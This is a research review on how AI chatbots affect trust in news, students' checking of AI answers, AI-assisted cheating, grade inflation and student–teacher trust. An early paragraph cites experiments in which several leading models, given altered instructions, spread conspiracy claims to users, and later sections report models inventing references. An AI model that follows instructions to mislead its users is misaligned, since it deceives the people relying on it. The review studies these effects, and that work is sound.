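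The demand argument fits propaganda better than it fits chatbots' mistakes, because it assumes that somebody is pushing false content at people who have little interest in it. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week (Hackenburg et al., 2026), and some of them choose to ask about politics. A voter who asks when registration closes and gets the wrong date never wanted misinformation, and nobody had to distribute it to her. The sceptics are probably right that easily generated text has not caused a flood of persuasive lies, but this has little bearing on ordinary errors in answers that people have asked for.

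It also leaves open what would happen if a company or government changed the instructions of a popular chatbot. The conspiracy experiments suggest that several leading models would have followed the new instructions and that many users would have believed their answers. Whoever made the change would not need to find an audience, because a popular chatbot already has one.

### Has public trust fallen?

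Several surveys show low or falling trust, but most of the decline happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that AI text is making people doubt everything.

News is the clearest case of declining trust. In Gallup polls in the 1970s, about seven in ten Americans said they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. That share had fallen to about a third by 2016 and was 28% in 2025. Chesney and Citron already described "mounting distrust of traditional sources of news" in 2019, and Schiff and colleagues cite a survey from that year in which 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes. *It's All Fake News!* (Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the erosion of American trust in the news media. But in the Reuters Institute's annual survey of dozens of countries, the share of people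 who said they trusted most news most of the time was 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Confidence in scientists and universities fell before LLMs became widespread and then recovered slightly. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, to 73% in 2023, then rose to 76% in 2024. Gallup found that 57% of Americans had high confidence in higher education in 2015, compared with 36% in 2023 and 42% in 2025. These small recoveries are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had caused a collapse in trust by then, though they don't show that chatbots helped.

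Social trust changes more slowly. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. A large Pew survey in 2023 and 2024 also found 34%. Researchers attribute the decline to factors such as inequality and generational change, but they disagree about how much each contributed.

None of these surveys can isolate the effect of AI. Chatbots became available to nearly everyone in a country at about the same time, so there is no comparable group without them. The same years included the end of a pandemic, high inflation and bitter elections, any of which could move trust by several points. Asking people whether AI has made them trust the news less doesn't solve the problem, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds and may repeat what they have heard about AI.

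Even if nothing else had changed, ordinary polls are too small to detect an effect like the one in the German experiment. If AI lowered the share of people who trust the news from 40% to 39%, a pollster would need to interview nearly 40,000 people before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Most national polls include one or two thousand. Researchers could test this better by comparing similar places where people started using chatbots at different times, or by repeating something like the newspaper's quiz for months with people who don't already subscribe to a good paper.

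## Do students check what AI tells them?

Many students use AI answers without checking them. Fewer than half of students who use AI say they usually check. In experiments, people often accept wrong answers even when they have time and a reason to look for mistakes.

### What students say

*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, includes an Opinium survey of 1,000 university students in Britain from April 2026. The survey asked only the 899 students who said they used AI how often they "check or verify the output before using it", for example by looking at original sources. Of these, 15% said always, 28% usually, 37% sometimes, 15% rarely and 4% never. This means 43% usually or always check, which the headline of Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) rounds up to half. The figure for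 workers was similar, at 44%.

Students also reported which of six problems had ever appeared in AI-generated work they used. The widely reported 85% is the share who picked at least one, but the list includes bland writing and the wrong tone. Factual errors had affected 37% of students, and made-up sources, quotes or statistics had affected 31%. Some students probably picked both, so between 37% and 68% had come across at least one of these two problems. Students who never check are unlikely to discover an invented source, so more students have probably used one than know it.

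The 43% figure is probably also too high. People like to describe themselves as careful, and the question let students decide what counts as checking, so a student who only reread the answer could give the same response as one who opened every source. Ding and colleagues recorded what chatbot users did and found that users hovered over a reference in only about one in ten of the answers that had any. Those users had less at stake than a student with an essay to hand in, but the gap between the two figures is large.

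Most British undergraduates use other sources that they could check AI answers against. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*. In their studies, 37% leaned towards AI, 34% towards traditional sources such as textbooks, webpages and lecture notes, and 29% used both equally. Only 8% mostly used AI and rarely anything else. The survey doesn't show whether students compare AI answers with their other sources. Students do seem less worried about errors than before, as the share who said false results made them less likely to use AI fell from 51% to 35% in a year. Some of that confidence may be justified, since models improved over the same period.

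### What happens when the answer is wrong

Students can't report errors they never noticed, so researchers have planted errors and watched what people do. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

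In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a GPT-4o chatbot next to each question. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot. In the third experiment, some people could also earn money for right answers and were told after each question whether they had got it right. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

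| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were more confident than people working alone, at 77 compared with 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident.

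Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count anyone who consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer as having surrendered. This probably overstates how often people surrender. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, so some participants would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. Others may have thought about its explanation and found it convincing.

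The comparison between groups is better evidence. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points across all questions, including the many on which people never opened the chatbot. If wrong advice had no effect on those questions, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where people did open the chatbot.

The same figures also give a reason to trust the chatbot. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with a chatbot got 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for people without one, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Most chatbots are right far more often than that. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible.

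In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people, across five experiments, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always answer "I don't know". In one experiment, people without AI gave that answer on 44% of questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask an AI. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as summaries do in search engines.

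These participants had no particular reason to think an AI would be bad at film trivia, and newer models the researchers tried got most of the questions right. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often AI misleads people. But the disappearance of "I don't know" matters for checking, because a student who realises she doesn't know something has a reason to look it up.

Neither team gave people a realistic chance to look anything up. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance, and these experiments mainly measured reliance. Someone who relied on a wrong answer about a turtle might still have checked a statistic for an essay.

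### Can students find an error when they look for one?

In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen tested this with 211 second-year students at a British business school who were studying econometrics, the use of statistics to analyse economic data. One piece of coursework included an answer written by ChatGPT that contained an error, and the instructions told students to assess the answer's econometrics and ignore its style. This part was worth 15% of the assessment grade, according to the researchers' account in Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?* The students had training, resources and a good reason to find the error, but only 20% found it.

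Carelessness can't easily explain this result, since the students' marks depended on looking. Those who found the error tended to have stronger academic records, write better and be more sceptical of AI. Skill at applying memorised knowledge helped less. However, the result comes from one answer, by a version of ChatGPT that was already old when the results were published, and a more obvious mistake would have given a higher detection rate. Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* also reports a follow-up survey on how news of the low detection rate affected other students' confidence. The survey adds little, because it had 43 respondents and the paper's table and text disagree about the direction of the effect.

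Engineering students at Duke University did much better. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 of them four GPT-5.1 solutions to introductory physics questions, two right and two wrong. The students accepted only 8% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21% of the right ones.

The difference is most plausibly due to how well the students knew the subject. The Duke questions were multiple choice and covered basic mechanics and electricity, which the students had studied, so many could work out the answer themselves and compare it with the AI's. The business students had to find a flaw in an explanation of material they were still learning. The two tests differ in other ways, though, and 38 volunteers judging two wrong solutions is a small sample. At Duke, students who used AI more often did somewhat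 worse, but this may be because weaker students use it more.

Students who don't know enough to judge a text's content judge it by how it reads. *Helping Students Identify Hallucinations and Misinformation in Common Public Issues* (2026), a talk at Winona State University in Minnesota, describes an exercise in which students looked for planted errors. They generally found them by noticing sudden changes in style or examples that didn't fit the argument. They did little to challenge a passage claiming that terrain theory, a discredited account of disease, could replace germ theory. Looking for such clues works when a teacher has inserted the errors, but it would miss most of a chatbot's own mistakes, which are written in the same smooth prose as the rest of its answer. Deutsch and Oca cite a 2024 experiment in which participants missed nearly 40% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming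 questions, and often preferred those answers for their clarity and professional tone.

Students' confidence is a poor guide to whether they need to check what AI tells them. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students who had an AI tool but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident, while those who had the tool and feedback from lecturers scored highest. The summary gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

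### When is checking worth the time?

A mostly accurate chatbot makes checking seem wasteful. If 1 answer in 50 is wrong and each check takes five minutes, a student spends an average of just over four hours checking for each error she finds. If her checks catch only half of the errors, that rises to more than eight hours. Checking everything makes sense for her only if catching an error is worth more to her than that time, and a wrong date in an essay might lose her one mark.

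When students don't check AI answers, some of the burden falls on other people. If each of 200 students puts ten unchecked answers into an essay, and each answer has the same 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, about 18% of the essays, or roughly 37, will contain at least one error, and the tutor won't know which ones. Each student may have made a reasonable decision about her own time, but together they leave the tutor with far more to check.

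A student can check AI-generated text much more effectively by choosing what to check, such as its references. When Topaz and colleagues tested models without web search, even the best one invented about 10% of its references. At that rate, a student who spends two minutes searching for each reference would find an invented one every 20 minutes on average. An invented reference could also get the student into much more trouble than a wrong date.

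False alarms further discourage students from checking a chatbot that is usually right. If students judged solutions as they did at Duke, but only 20 in every 1,000 were wrong, they would reject about 18 of the 20 wrong solutions and 206 of the 980 right ones, so only about one in twelve of their doubts would be justified. A student who kept finding that the chatbot had been right could reasonably conclude that her doubts were worthless, even though they would have caught nearly every error.

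None of these experiments gave different groups chatbots with different error rates, so they don't directly test whether a chatbot's good record makes people check less. But people became more critical when they could see the mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers people rejected from 20% to 42%. Even then, as the table shows, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot.

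That experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which helped. Marcoccia and colleagues tried money alone, paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one. In the first experiment with these stakes, people asked the AI for help on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and the share they got right rose from 10% to 17%. This change was modest compared with the effect of having AI at all. Feedback may therefore account for much of the improvement Shaw and Nave found, though the tasks were too different to be sure. Students rarely get such feedback. If nobody notices a wrong figure in a student's essay, she will think the chatbot is more accurate than it is.

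In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure seems to have harmed people's ability to correct a chatbot's error more than their willingness to doubt it. Some people had only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 33%, compared with 47% for people with no limit. People with the time limit did not consult the chatbot more, and they were about as likely to follow its wrong answers (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). But when they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely to find the right one. Outside the laboratory, a student in a hurry can also skip the check. Checking uses up some of the time that AI saves, and 45% of students in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey gave saving time as a reason to use AI.

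Checking is harder in real projects than in the five-minute example because later work builds on earlier answers. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and then came to depend on it more, turning to it again when they got stuck. One student said that it "started changing a ton of things at once", which made it hard to tell whether it was on the right track. Another could not work out a mistake alone and got a correct explanation from a second model. A check that would have taken five minutes at the start can take hours once a student no longer understands her own project.

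These are students' descriptions of their experience, so they don't show how common the problem is. The business school test also took place in a real course, but the students were told to look for errors. None of these studies recorded what students looked up while writing an ordinary assignment, so the main evidence of how often they check is their own estimates.

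## How common is AI-assisted cheating, and what does it do to the value of a degree?

Almost all British undergraduates have used AI to prepare assessed work, and about one in eight has put AI-generated text straight into it. The only one of these figures that measures cheating comes from a separate British survey, in which about one in twenty regular AI users admitted to using it most or all of the time when the rules forbid it. The effect on the value of a degree is less clear. At one American university, A grades became more common in courses with a lot of writing and coding, but a study of another university found little change that could confidently be attributed to AI.

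### Using AI and breaking a rule

In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 94% of undergraduates had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, up from just over half in the 2024 edition. The survey also found that 95% had used AI during the academic year, but this figure means little by itself because the options included translation software and automatic captions on YouTube. The table compares what students had ever done for assessed work with what they considered acceptable.

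| Use of AI for assessed work | Had done it | Considered it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

The last row is the closest to what most people mean by cheating with a chatbot. The share of students who had done this rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in the latest survey. The share who considered it acceptable rose from 6% to 15% in the last year. But some of the 12% had permission, since some courses now allow or require AI, and some of the 25% who edited the text first were breaking a rule. The question also asked whether students had *ever* done these things, so a student who pasted a chatbot's paragraph into one assignment counts the same as one who did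 it in every assignment.

Results differ when surveys directly ask students about following rules. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven British universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if their instructions ruled it out. Among habitual users, 5.2% said they used it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden. If both percentages describe roughly the same students, more than a quarter of users fall in between. The survey could therefore support an estimate that about one in twenty users cheats, or that up to a third might.

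In that survey, 32% of students said they did not use AI for their studies, whereas only 6% of Stephenson and Armstrong's respondents had used it for none of the listed tasks. The samples differ, and a list of specific tasks reminds people of uses they would not otherwise count as using AI. Students who object to AI may also have been keener to answer a survey about it.

### How to count cheats without asking anyone to confess

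The largest study of AI-assisted cheating appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American public research universities in spring 2024. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, reports that about two thirds of the students used generative AI and that at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. That would be about 6% of all the students surveyed. The cheating rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

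Students have a reason to deny cheating, so the researchers asked indirectly, reportedly by a method called list randomisation. Students are randomly split into two groups. One group sees four innocent statements, such as "I have missed a lecture this term", and each student reports only how many are true of her, not which ones. The other group sees the same four statements plus one about cheating with AI. If the first group reports 1.80 on average and the second reports 1.89, the extra 0.09 must come from the added statement, so about 9% of students have cheated with AI. A student who answers "2" doesn't reveal whether she has cheated. Only a student who answers "5" reveals that she has, so researchers choose innocent statements that rarely all apply to one person.

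This privacy makes the estimate much noisier, because variation in how many lectures people miss is mixed in with the answer. Suppose students' counts typically differ from the average by about 1. With 1,000 students in each group, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself. A direct yes-or-no question to the same 2,000 people would be about seven times as precise, if they told the truth. If half of the roughly 63,000 AI users in Chirikov's study saw each list, the margin would be under 2 points, so the overall figure is fairly reliable. Figures for single subjects are less reliable because they come from far fewer students.

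The researchers found more cheating outside STEM subjects than within them, and only 5% among biology students. Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell, two biology education researchers, doubt that biology students are more honest. In Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026), they point out that the study asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own, knowing that it might not be allowed. A student who gets a chatbot to answer a multiple-choice quiz has not obviously submitted any content, and large biology courses rely heavily on questions with one right answer. The differences between subjects may therefore partly reflect the kinds of assessment they use.

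The same wording probably makes the overall figure too low. Chirikov told Kapoor that the estimate is conservative because students had to recognise that their use was against the rules, and the rules vary from course to course. The wording also raises the figure slightly, because "might not be allowed" includes students who were unsure but whose lecturer would not have minded.

The survey's age is a bigger problem. Chirikov himself said it feels "from a past life already". Chan and Brownell note that chatbots gained the ability to handle images and audio in May 2024, while the survey was still running, and that models capable of longer reasoning arrived that September. Students' use of AI has also changed. Stephenson and Armstrong found a fourfold rise in pasted AI text. That finding comes from a different country and a different question, but the American rate has probably risen too.

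Daily users cheated at a higher rate than monthly users in 2024, which is another reason to expect cheating to grow as more students use AI daily. If both groups kept their 2024 rates, a university where half of users were daily and half monthly would have a cheating rate of 16.5%. Chirikov cautions that nobody knows whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more. If the latter is true, newer daily users may be more honest than the early ones, and the rate would rise by less.

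### What teenagers think everyone else is doing

Surveys about other people's cheating produce much higher numbers. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers published in February 2026, McClain, Anderson and colleagues found that 59% thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, 14% thought it happened rarely or never, and 15% were unsure. Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% thought this cheating happened regularly.

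The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) points out that the survey did not ask teenagers whether they had used a chatbot to write essays or other assignments. They did report milder uses, such as research, help with mathematics problems and editing their own writing. The survey therefore can't test the theory that people describe their own behaviour when they talk about others, which would make the 59% a more accurate estimate than teenagers' own admissions.

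Cheating can also be very visible even when few students do it. Suppose that 9% of students cheat with AI, and that each student knows whether 20 others do. About 85% of students would then know at least one person who cheats, and many could honestly say that it happens regularly. This perception matters even if the rate is low. One undergraduate in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey complained that other students were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work", and a student who believes this has less reason to do her own.

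### More cheating, or a different kind?

Cheating was very common before chatbots. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and Sarah Miles, writing in the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan, cite older research in which 80% or more of high school students had cheated in some way. An interview with Lee and Pope by the Stanford Graduate School of Education puts the share who reported cheating in the previous month at 60% to 70%, about the same before and after ChatGPT. These figures cover everything from copying homework to inventing an excuse to miss a test, so they aren't comparable with Chirikov's 9%.

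Most of the before-and-after evidence comes from Challenge Success, a Stanford-affiliated nonprofit that surveys American high schools. Its first study compared the same three schools before and after ChatGPT's release, and Challenge Success says cheating stayed relatively stable. Its second surveyed 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after the release. Challenge Success' *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the spread of AI had still not changed the pattern.

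Larger surveys suggest that some students have swapped one kind of cheating for another. Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares answers from three periods between winter 2024 and autumn 2025, with 6,499 to 22,460 students in each. Students became less likely to work together when told to work alone and slightly less likely to copy someone's homework, but slightly more likely to use a chatbot as an unauthorised aid. Rates of most other kinds of cheating did not change.

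This is decent evidence against a surge in cheating in American high schools, but the three-period comparison starts more than a year after ChatGPT came out, so it misses any initial jump. The number of students also varies so much between periods that the mix of schools has probably changed. And a school that pays attention to its students' stress and honesty may not be typical.

The share of students who cheat can stay steady while those students cheat more. If 70% of students cheat in a given month, that figure doesn't change when one of them goes from copying one worksheet to having a chatbot write five essays. Lee, Pope and Miles report that 21% to 30% of students in 2019, depending on the type of school, had copied or paraphrased a few sentences from another source without acknowledging it, compared with 25% to 31% in 2023. They treat the difference as noise. But a student who pastes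 in a chatbot's paragraph may not think of it as copying from a source, so the question could miss students who switched from copying sources to using a chatbot.

About one high school student in ten admits to having AI write a whole paper. Lee, Pope and Miles say that similar numbers handed in copied or bought papers before chatbots, but they don't give a figure. If they are right, chatbots have mostly replaced essay mills and classmates as the source of these papers. There is no equally good baseline for universities, and the rise from 3% to 12% in Stephenson and Armstrong's surveys is hard to explain only by students switching from other ways of cheating.

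### What happens to a grade

Students who cheat are hard to identify, so even a small number of them gives anyone reading a transcript reason to doubt everybody's coursework. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of American teachers in which 53% of the national sample said they were concerned about the difficulty of assessing learning when students use AI.

AI-assisted cheating distorts a grade more when more of the grade comes from unsupervised work. If two students' own work deserves 80 and 50, in essays and exams alike, those are their final marks when they write their own essays. If a chatbot writes both students' essays to a standard of 80 and a supervised exam counts for half of the mark, they finish with 80 and 65, which halves the gap. If the essays count for everything, both get 80. The gap that remains is proportional to the weight of the exam, which is an example of secure assessment,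 meaning that the assessor can see who is doing the work.

The example also implies that AI-assisted cheating should appear in university records as higher average marks with a narrower spread. Both effects should be strongest in courses that rely on unsupervised work that AI does well.

### Evidence from Texas

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, found roughly this pattern in more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas. He used a language model to determine, from each course's syllabus for autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, what share of the required tasks involved writing or coding. He then used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in grades over the same years, to test whether grades rose more after the release in courses where that share was larger.

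After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of writing and coding than in courses with none. The average grade rose by 0.12 points more on a four-point scale, and the spread of grades narrowed. Before ChatGPT, there was no clear difference in trend between the two kinds of course.

In an average course, only 24% of tasks involved writing or coding, which corresponds to a rise of about 3 points, not 13. Across all 319 courses, the share of A grades rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

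Rising grades could mean that AI helped students to learn, or that stronger students chose those courses. To test these explanations, Chirikov divided the courses by how much homework counted towards the final grade. Better learning should raise exam results too, so it should raise grades in both groups. In courses where homework counted for 30% or less, the effect on A grades was about 2 points, and could easily have been due to chance. Where homework counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger. This is the paper's best evidence that AI was doing students' work.

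Another of Chirikov's checks provides only weak evidence. Chatbots can't give a talk for a student, so courses with many oral presentations should show no effect, and he reports that they showed none. But the estimate was 6 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it is compatible with no effect or with an effect larger than the one for writing and coding.

### A second university, and a less alarming answer

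Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, looked for the same effect at a large public university in the Midwest. Their main analysis covers about 1.2 million grades from 1,391 courses between 2016 and 2025. They used syllabuses from 2019 to measure how much of the final grade came from work done out of the instructor's sight, instead of counting writing and coding tasks.

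Zumel Dumlao and colleagues compared grades in the ChatGPT years with grades in two earlier periods and got different results. Relative to 2016–2019, average grades in wholly unsupervised courses rose by 0.01 points more than in wholly supervised ones, which is effectively no difference. Relative to the pandemic years of 2020–2022, they rose by 0.07 points more, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither period is a clean baseline, because the pandemic moved exams online and probably made marking more lenient, and courses returned to normal at different speeds. The researchers draw conclusions only when both comparisons agree, which they did not here. They could, however, rule out an effect above 0.11 points, which is less than half the difference between a B− and a B.

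The two studies differ more in their interpretations than in their numbers. On a common scale, most of the Midwestern estimates are statistically indistinguishable from Chirikov's. The Midwestern comparison with 2016–2019 shows a 10.7-point rise in the share of A grades, close to Chirikov's 13, although A grades were already becoming more common in those courses before ChatGPT. The comparison with 2020–2022 shows a 3-point rise, which could be chance. Chirikov's result held up when he left out autumn 2020, but he can't fully separate it from the effects of the pandemic either.

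A third study, of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university, found that grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied on work done at home. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues point out that this effect, too, becomes statistically insignificant under the strictest comparisons. The studies also differ on who gained. In Israel, weaker students gained the most, while in Texas the main change was that A− and B+ grades became As.

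An effect of this size is small compared with the grade inflation universities already had without AI. Chirikov cites figures from Harvard, where the share of A grades rose from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025. At the Midwestern university, the average grade was rising by about 0.03 points a year before the pandemic, so the largest effect the researchers couldn't rule out equals less than four years of that rise.

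### Do grades still sort students?

Average grades only indirectly measure whether a degree means less. If everyone's mark rises by the same amount, employers can still tell who did best. Conversely, an instructor who marks to a fixed curve gives the same number of As however many students cheat. Chirikov himself says in Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* that flat grades do not show that "assessment is valid".

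Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also examined which students get good grades. Before the pandemic, a student who had scored 100 points higher than a classmate on the SAT, an American university admissions test, earned on average 0.21 more grade points in the same course. If chatbots were letting weaker students match stronger ones, this link should have weakened most in courses with a lot of unsupervised work. The researchers detected no additional weakening in those courses and could rule out one of more than about a sixth. The link weakened across courses in general, but they don't attribute this to AI because it also happened in supervised courses.

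This suggests that grades still reflect ability, but it is weak evidence about effort. An admissions test taken at 17 can't show whether a student did the reading for a history course at 20, which grades used to partly reflect. If AI lets students of every ability level get by without doing the work, grades could stop reflecting effort and still correlate with test scores. Another problem is that, from 2021, applicants could choose not to submit scores. Restricting the analysis to earlier entrants gave a similar result, but left mostly older students in the ChatGPT years.

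### Would employers notice?

None of the three grade studies measured what employers think or do. Chirikov argues that if grades in writing and coding courses increasingly reflect a chatbot's work, employers who rely on transcripts will make worse hiring decisions and will need other ways to test applicants. That follows if employers pay close attention to grades, but his data can't show whether they do.

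Research on older kinds of grade inflation suggests that it harms students in ways employers might never see directly. Chirikov cites a 2026 study by Denning and colleagues, *Easy A's, less pay*, which found that pupils of teachers who inflated grades later had lower test scores, were less likely to go to college and earned less over their lifetimes. These pupils seem to learn less because getting a good grade for little work gives them less reason to do more. Chirikov expects the same from AI, since students who receive high marks may overestimate what they know.

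If employers lost faith in grades, they might turn to reputation, as employers on the freelance marketplace did when cover letters became less informative. New graduates have no track record, so employers might instead rely on the name of the university, a test of their own or a personal recommendation. Relying on the university's name would most hurt excellent students at little-known universities, because grades were their main way of standing out.

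Many employers ask only whether an applicant has a degree. AI matters to them only if it helps students pass who would otherwise have failed. The Israeli study found fewer failures, but neither American study found a clear change. In the Midwestern university's records, however, students failed fewer than 1% of their courses, so the failure rate could fall very little.

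## What has happened to trust between students and teachers?

Teachers and students each overestimate how much AI use the other group reports, and many students worry about being falsely accused of cheating. It is harder to say whether the two groups trust each other less than they did before ChatGPT, because most researchers have asked about fears and guesses at a single point in time instead of measuring trust over time.

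*How does GenAI affect trust in teacher-student relationships?* (Luo, 2024) defines trust, as education research commonly does, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone who seems kind, reliable, competent, honest and open. A teacher is vulnerable when she marks an essay that she did not watch anyone write, as is a student who tells her that a chatbot helped with it.

### What teachers think students are doing

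*Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß et al., 2026) surveyed 113 teachers and 123 students at German universities (the paper's methods section swaps the two numbers). Both groups reported how often they used AI for six academic tasks, such as writing and literature research, and how much AI contributed to the result. Each group then predicted the other's answers. For accurate predictions, students earned a bonus and teachers earned a larger donation to a charity of their choice.

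Students reported using AI more than teachers did, and handing over more of the work, by about 16 points on a scale from 0 (all me) to 100 (all AI). But teachers predicted far more student use than students reported. Students also overestimated teachers' use, apparently because they assumed teachers used AI much as they themselves did. Teachers did not predict better, although the researchers had expected them to because they see the work of so many students.

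The paper reports that both groups overestimated by about 1 point on a five-point frequency scale and 26 points out of 100 for AI's contribution. These figures are upper limits on the average overestimate, which is probably smaller. The researchers measured how far each prediction fell from the other group's average in either direction, so predictions that were too low raised the figures instead of lowering them.

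Teachers may also have been less wrong than they seem, because their answers were judged against what students said they did. Researchers at the University of Chicago suspect that students understate their AI use out of shame, even in anonymous surveys. One of them, Alex Kale, told the public broadcaster KQED that students don't want classmates to think they are dishonest or can't do the work. The teachers in the sample may also not be typical, since they were only about a tenth of the 1,091 who began the survey.

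Albers and colleagues argue that teachers who overestimate AI use may trust students too little and impose very strict rules, but they did not measure trust. Their argument is reasonable, though a teacher who expects heavy AI use may not object to it, especially if her course allows it.

Many teachers don't know what their students do. Albers and colleagues cite interviews from 2023 in which nearly all of the university teachers said so. *How teachers build trust with students in the presence of GenAI* describes focus groups at Lund University in Sweden, where teachers thought a lot about AI's influence on teaching and assessment but were often unsure what to do about it.

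### Fear of a false accusation

In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey of British undergraduates, 42% said the risk that their institution would accuse them of cheating made them less likely to use AI. This was the most common deterrent, though the share had fallen from 53% a year earlier. Some of the students who worried about false accusations said they had never used AI to write an assignment. One avoided certain words in case they made essays look machine-written.

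A YouGov poll of 2,373 British students, commissioned by a company that sells support services to students, found that 52% felt stressed about "being accused of cheating when I did nothing wrong". Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) leads with 75%, but that figure covers only students who use AI. The two figures may largely reflect the same answers, since 71% of the students used AI, and 75% of that group is about 53% of all the students polled. Students who had used AI only a few times were more likely to worry about an accusation than regular users. The worry may fade with experience, or worried students may avoid AI.

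This fear can arise even where a university does not scan essays for AI use. For *Time, emotions and moral judgements*, Bearman, Fawns and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 79 students at four Australian universities. One student believed her university scanned essays for AI use, so she ran her work through a free online checker first to be safe, although none of the four universities had an AI checker.

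The focus groups belong to a larger project. Its main paper on students' feelings, *Feeling AI* by Oberg, Liang and colleagues (2026), adds a survey of 8,021 students at the same universities. About half expressed optimism about AI, about half expressed scepticism, and many felt both. In *Shame and fear won’t fix students’ AI use*, Marshall and Jim report that some students in the focus groups felt guilty even about uses that their courses allowed, and one said universities were "looking to catch" students. Oberg and colleagues argue that universities enforce integrity partly through shame and fear, and that this could damage relationships between teachers and students. They connect this climate of shame and fear to Australia's regulator, which in 2024 required every university to submit an action plan on AI.

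The link to the regulator is an interpretation, because the study has no comparison group of students under a different regime. Marshall and Jim compare the Australian students with those in their own British research, who worried more about unclear guidance than about getting caught. They conclude that a regulator that focuses first on cheating makes conscientious students feel worse and does not prevent misuse. But Britain and Australia differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that. Student Voice AI's *Students’ mixed feelings about AI* (2026) also points out that the Australian students chose to take part, so the percentages don't describe students in general. The project began in 2024, and UTS's *GenAI’s disruption of HigherEd* reports that the team has since run a larger survey and is still analysing it.

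### Hiding what the rules allow

Fear of being judged can lead students to hide AI use that their teachers allow. Luo interviewed 11 students at a university in Asia that trains teachers. The university gave every student access to ChatGPT and required a declaration of AI use with each assignment. One student knew that her professor allowed ChatGPT for brainstorming, grammar and structure, but she hesitated to declare it because he might think she had used it too much, or mark her below classmates who had not used it. Another expected a teacher to see the declaration as a sign of poor English or a lack of independence.

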